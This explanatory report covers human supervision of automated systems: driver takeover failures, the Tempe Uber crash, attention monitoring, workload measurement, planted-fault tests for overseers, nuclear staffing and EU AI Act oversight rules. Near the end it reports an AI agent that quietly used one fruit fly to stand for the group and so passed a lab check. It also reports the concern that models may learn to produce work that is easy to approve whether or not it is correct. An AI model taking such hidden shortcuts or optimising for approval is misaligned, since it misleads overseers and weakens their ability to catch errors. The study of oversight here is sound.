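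Some drivers never take over when the car doesn't issue a takeover request. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System*. Twenty people drove in a simulator, both by hand and with automatic control. They were less alert and reported less effort with the automation. When the automation then failed to keep a safe distance from another vehicle, drivers had to take over the speed control, but only half did.

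With 20 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The failure also left an uncomfortably short gap rather than an obvious, imminent crash, so some drivers may have noticed it and decided to wait. An average takeover time would still not show this result, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. Researchers therefore need to report what share of people fail to act, as well as how quickly the others respond.

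### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour under automatic control, with an operator there to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

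| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
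| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been moving, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had deliberately delayed braking by one second because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take control. But the car did not alert the operator when the second began, so the design transferred responsibility to the operator without telling them.

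A rough calculation suggests that an earlier alert could have given the operator time to stop. At 45 miles an hour the car covered 20 metres a second, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. If it had alerted the operator when it first detected Herzberg, about 110 metres away, an average takeover of 2.7 seconds would have left nearly 60 metres for braking. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for an average driver. Full automatic braking at that point could not have prevented the collision either, but it would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to about 18.

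Alerting the operator to every object that the software couldn't classify might have produced constant false alarms. An attentive operator could have responded without an alert. The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because they were distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip. That distraction went beyond the usual decline in attention over a long watch, so the crash doesn't show that a conscientious operator would have failed.

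The report also held Uber responsible for conditions that made such a failure likely and left no safeguard against it. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which gave the remaining person more to do and removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was in control. The Safety Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk.

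After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Restoring automatic braking was an option that depended less on anyone's attention, because it left the operator fewer failures to catch.

### Monitoring the driver

Partially automated cars have often checked the driver's attention with a sensor that detects small movements of the steering wheel, but a driver can satisfy the sensor with one hand while reading a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes works better because it measures where the driver is looking.

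Regulators increasingly require cars to monitor drivers' attention. The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires a distraction warning in new models from July 2024 and in every new car from July 2026. The system must warn a driver who keeps looking down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres an hour, or for six seconds at lower speeds. The rule applies to manual driving too. UN Regulation 171, which covers partial automation, requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged and to step up its warnings if not.

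Timing individual glances makes sense because they can get longer even when the total time looking away doesn't, as the 2026 study of city driving found. The US guidelines for in-car devices that Vasta and Biondi cite set a stricter limit of two seconds for a single glance, and 12 seconds in total for a task. Some researchers consider those limits too strict.

In the Tempe crash, the operator's last long glance began about six seconds before impact, so a 3.5-second limit would have triggered a warning with about 2.5 seconds left. The car would have been 50 metres away and needed 30 metres to stop, leaving one second to react. Most drivers would need longer. Warnings during earlier glances might have helped more, by getting the operator to put the phone away or by alerting the company to the problem.

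Eye-tracking cameras can't detect whether a driver understands what he or she sees, since someone can face the road while thinking about something else. The cameras' warnings also need well-chosen thresholds, because a driver who gets one for every glance at a mirror will soon look for a way to switch them off.

The drone company could put a similar camera on its operators, but its drones can also wait in place for help, which a car in traffic usually can't do. If an operator needs five seconds to notice an alert, 20 to work out the drone's situation and 15 to land it, the drone has to stay safe for 40 seconds after it sends the alert. These figures are again illustrative averages, so the company should allow for slower operators by designing the drone to hover for perhaps two minutes. If nobody has accepted control by then, the drone should land itself at a site the operator approved before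 take-off.

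## Measuring workload and testing the supervision

The drone company can estimate that an operator needs 40 seconds to take over a drone, but it has to test operators to learn whether they can do it in that time late in a shift, with messages waiting and no fault since morning. Researchers can measure how hard a supervisor is working and how much the supervisor knows about the system. But even a supervisor with a comfortable workload and good knowledge of the system may miss a failure, so the company also needs to test directly whether supervisors notice failures.

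### Asking people about their workload

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that the US space agency developed in the 1980s. After a task, the person marks six scales, each scored from 0 to 100. In the original version, people also weight the scales by comparing them in pairs, but many researchers use the unweighted average. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from 30 expert operators who worked in crews of three in a simulated nuclear control room.

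| Scale | What the person rates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and searching the task took | 45 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 19 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 30 |
| Performance | How far the person fell short of success | 25 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 31 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the person felt | 18 |
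| Overall | Average of the six | 28 |

The overall workload score of 28 is low partly because it averages a moderate mental demand with a low physical one. On a second questionnaire, about which mental processes they had used, the same operators rated spatial attention at 77 out of 100 and short-term memory at 71. A designer who saw only the overall score might add another map to a control room where operators already rely heavily on spatial attention.

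The ratings also rely on memory. An operator who has had 55 quiet minutes and five very busy ones must give the whole hour a single rating, which can hide the peak. Asking for a quick rating every two minutes, as Balfe and colleagues did with railway signallers, would show the peak but interrupt the work. Researchers have not agreed on a score at which overload begins, so the questionnaire is more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding whether one is acceptable.

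### Measuring spare capacity

Another way to measure workload is to give people a secondary task and see how well they do it with the capacity they have left. A researcher might ask the drone operator to put the drones first and do simple sums when possible. If the operator completes fewer sums with a new display, the display has probably increased the workload. But the sums are extra work, and some operators may neglect the drones to do them. Spoken sums might also fail to reveal that a display overloads the eyes, because doing sums aloud and watching a display draw on different mental resources. Part of the normal job, such as answering customers' messages, makes a less artificial secondary task.

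The detection-response task is a standardised secondary task that takes very little effort. Every three to five seconds, the person feels a vibration, sees a light or hears a tone, and presses a button. Slower responses suggest that the main task is using more capacity. Researchers discard responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and count anything slower than 2.5 seconds as a miss. Vibration suits people who work at screens because they can notice it without looking away. Boredom can also slow responses, so researchers can't always tell from this measure whether a person has too much work or too little.

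Eye and brain measures don't require any extra response from the operator. Pupils widen with mental effort, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and light sensors can track its blood oxygen. But the equipment can be expensive and hard to calibrate, and pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen.

Brain and heart measures can reveal effects that people don't report. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, describe two nuclear simulator studies in which these measures detected effects of automation and task type that participants' own ratings sometimes missed. Lin and colleagues cite another study in which people reported a lower workload with a touchscreen but showed more brain activity, made more navigation errors and missed more events. The extra brain activity could have meant closer attention, so the errors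 are the stronger reason to worry about the touchscreen.

### When the measures disagree

The code-reading experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* measured workload with a questionnaire and a detection-response task. Twenty computer science students each studied six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask the AI model Gemini for help on a second screen. After reading each piece, they answered four questions about it without AI and then rated their workload. For the detection-response task, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds during the reading and the questions.

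Students responded to the vibration 11.2 per cent more slowly in the tasks with AI, but their workload ratings did not change significantly. Their understanding of the code did not improve, with average scores of 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. The researchers had excluded periods when students were typing to the AI, because typing could delay a button press. Including those periods would have raised the slowdown to 13.5 per cent.

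The difference was 12.7 per cent during reading and 6.9 per cent during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. The researchers suggest that students who had relied on AI understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. Roughly a quarter had read the AI's explanations instead of the code. The code stayed on the screen during the questions, so some may have been reading it properly for the first time.

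The experiment is stronger evidence that using the AI took up mental capacity than that students were unaware of this. They rated their workload after the questions, so their ratings may mainly reflect that part of the task, where response times differed less. With only 20 students, the questionnaire could also have missed a modest change. Responding 11.2 per cent more slowly doesn't mean having 11.2 per cent more workload, because nobody has established how to convert one scale to the other.

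The result may not apply to professionals either. The participants were students, half of whom rarely or never used such AI tools, and the code was easy enough that they got full marks on about half the tasks. AI might be worth the extra effort on harder code, or take less effort when built into a developer's usual editor.

People can misjudge their time as well as their effort. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it.

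That slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. METR published new results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

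### Testing what the supervisor knows

To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. A drone operator might have to say which drone has the least battery power, whether that is enough for the current wind, and where the drone will be in two minutes. The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

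Freezing a simulator and turning off the screens before questioning operators is partly a test of memory. An operator who has forgotten a battery reading but knows exactly where to find it will score low, although a quick glance would be enough in practice. The method also requires a simulator, because the company can't freeze a fleet in flight. Researchers can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, but an operator may answer slowly because of other work. Repeated questions about batteries may also prompt operators to watch the batteries more closely than they normally would.

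### Planting faults

An operator may know every battery level and still approve a bad landing site, so the most direct test of supervision is to plant a fault and see whether the operator deals with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this test for people who oversee AI agents. An employer could respond to missed faults by giving the operator a break, a different task or more training.

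The drone company could run the test as follows:

1. Choose faults that operators are supposed to catch, and define a successful response and its deadline in advance. Reporting a drifting drone after it has hit a roof counts as a miss.
2. Include faults that trigger no alert and look normal at first glance.
3. Ask a separate group of operators to look for the faults with no other work to do. If they can't find them, the display is probably inadequate.
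4. Give the operators being tested their usual side tasks, since competing work causes many misses.
5. Run sessions as long as a normal shift and place most faults late, at unpredictable times.
6. Keep faults as rare as possible, preferably no more than one per session.
7. Record where operators look, how quickly they respond, what they do and how often they report faults that don't exist. An operator who rejects every proposal would catch every bad one.

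For AI agents, the hardest faults to catch may be those that leave the final answer looking right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes one from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's movement, then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the laboratory's check. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An employer could plant a similar fault to test whether reviewers check the method as well as the answer.

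A planted fault must not cause real harm. During live work, the software should block the faulty action even if the operator approves it. Operators should know that the company plants faults, but not when, and should treat every fault as real. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. If bonuses depend on the results, operators may learn to recognise the planted faults without getting better at catching real ones.

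### How many faults to plant

Suppose the company wants to show that operators miss fewer than 10 per cent of faults. If they really missed 10 per cent, their chance of catching n faults in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be below 0.05:

0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

The operators therefore have to catch 29 faults without a miss. The company needs more faults if it wants to show a lower miss rate or allow for one miss:

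| To show a miss rate below | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company should choose the number of faults and the number of permitted misses before the test begins. If it adds faults after each miss until the operators pass, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds. Even good operators can fail a small test. Operators who miss only 2 per cent of faults have a 56 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. With 46 faults and one permitted miss, their chance of passing rises to about 77 per cent.

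The calculation assumes that each fault is an independent trial with the same chance of a miss. Testing one operator with 29 faults provides no evidence about the others, while testing 29 operators with one fault each estimates the group's average but can't identify any who miss nearly everything. Anthropic's test of approval prompts used the second method, with one dangerous command per person. At one fault per three-hour session, 29 faults would take the drone company 87 hours of operators' time.

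### Why frequent faults flatter the result

The company could save most of those 87 hours by planting a fault every half-hour, but operators would soon learn to expect faults and check more often. The formula for the best checking interval shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, each check cost 10 pence and each minute of delay cost £1. Suppose the operator has five minutes to notice a stuck drone, and chooses the best interval for the rate of faults:

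| How often faults occur | Best interval between checks | Faults caught within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50,000 minutes (real work) | 100 minutes | 5% |
| Every three hours (test) | 6 minutes | 83% |
| Every half-hour (test) | 2.4 minutes | 100% |

These figures are illustrative, but the same operator, using the same screen, could catch every fault in the half-hourly test and miss 19 out of 20 at work. Even one fault per session is too many if operators attend enough sessions to learn the pattern. The most realistic test is an operator's first planted fault, late in a session in which nothing else has gone wrong. Even then, operators may be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested.

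Planting faults in ordinary work over several months would reduce this problem. If the company had 30 operators, planting one fault a month for each of them would give it 30 results a month. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Expecting planted faults may also help keep operators checking, but the company can't assume that operators will perform as well if it stops planting faults.

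### Evidence for nuclear staffing

Nuclear regulators use simulator evidence to decide whether a crew is large enough. US rules set a minimum number of licensed operators, but their staffing table does not cover control rooms that run more than two reactors. NuScale Power designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors controlled from one room, so it had to justify its own staffing level. It ran crews through demanding simulator scenarios and assessed their performance, workload and situation awareness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a minimum of six licensed operators for 12 reactors, and in 2021 it approved a plan for three operators.

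Lin and colleagues explain that workload profiles are one basis for judging a plant design against the Commission's review guidance, NUREG-0711. That guidance also calls for a final validation in a realistic simulator, with crews like those who will run the plant. The scenarios should include failures of the instruments and automation as well as plant accidents. Designers must specify in advance which measures will decide whether the design passes and which will only help explain the result.

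According to Watkins and colleagues, much of this guidance is based on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. The Commission began its own simulator programme partly to collect evidence from nuclear tasks. Regulators can use the programme's reports when making decisions, but the reports are not regulatory guidance or approval of a particular crew size.

In validation exercises, as in other short tests, crews know that something will probably go wrong. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that they can handle a demanding emergency than that they will notice a subtle fault after months of normal operation. It is still much better evidence than a staffing chart that shows every position filled.

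### What Article 14 requires

More broadly, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The category includes many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring, but an AI agent is not high-risk simply because it acts on its own.

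The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As appropriate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

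The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses. Its introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for systems that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

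| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on those dates will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Drones, aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws, so Article 14 would not directly govern the drone itself.

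Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Nor does it require a planted-fault test, though a provider could use one to support a claim that people can oversee its system effectively. The requirement about automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions did not prevent this bias. Article 26, which applies from the same dates, adds that organisations using high-risk systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Organisations could still meet these requirements on paper without finding out whether their overseers catch mistakes.

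### Why naming an overseer is not enough

Passi and Singh argue that to intervene effectively, an overseer must know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have meaningful control over it. They believe AI companies too often provide approval prompts and pause buttons without the information people need to use them. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about 36 minutes to read at 200 words a minute.

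They want AI companies to make it easy to trace each part of an answer back to the agent's work, and employers to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the agent. Otherwise, overseers may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The laboratory cases explain how oversight can fail, but they can't show how often it fails in ordinary work because they come from a team that was testing agents.

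Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who rely on AI agents get less practice at the underlying task, become worse at judging the agents' work, and then approve more of it without proper scrutiny. If developers train new models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is correct.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain of events. Automation research supports the concern about lost practice, but the effect depends on the skill. In the life-support experiment, manual control got slightly worse but diagnosis did not. Some of the newer evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays rather than people who supervised an agent. The effect on future models is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a potential feedback loop.

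They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. This reply is good for actions that are hard to undo, but weaker for code that can wait for a careful review. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust and can't fix fatigue or a lack of expertise. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that current safety rules still require oversight and that approvals from inattentive people are poor training data.

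The two papers share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the experiments with pilots, Anthropic's testers and people who monitored automation while busy strongly support their shared claim that appointing an overseer does not ensure effective oversight.

Some proposed remedies would take a lot of the overseer's attention. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This could stop the recommendation from influencing them, but the drone operator would have to plan each detour first and would lose all the time saved by automation. The company should therefore reserve this check for a few decisions where a mistake would be serious.
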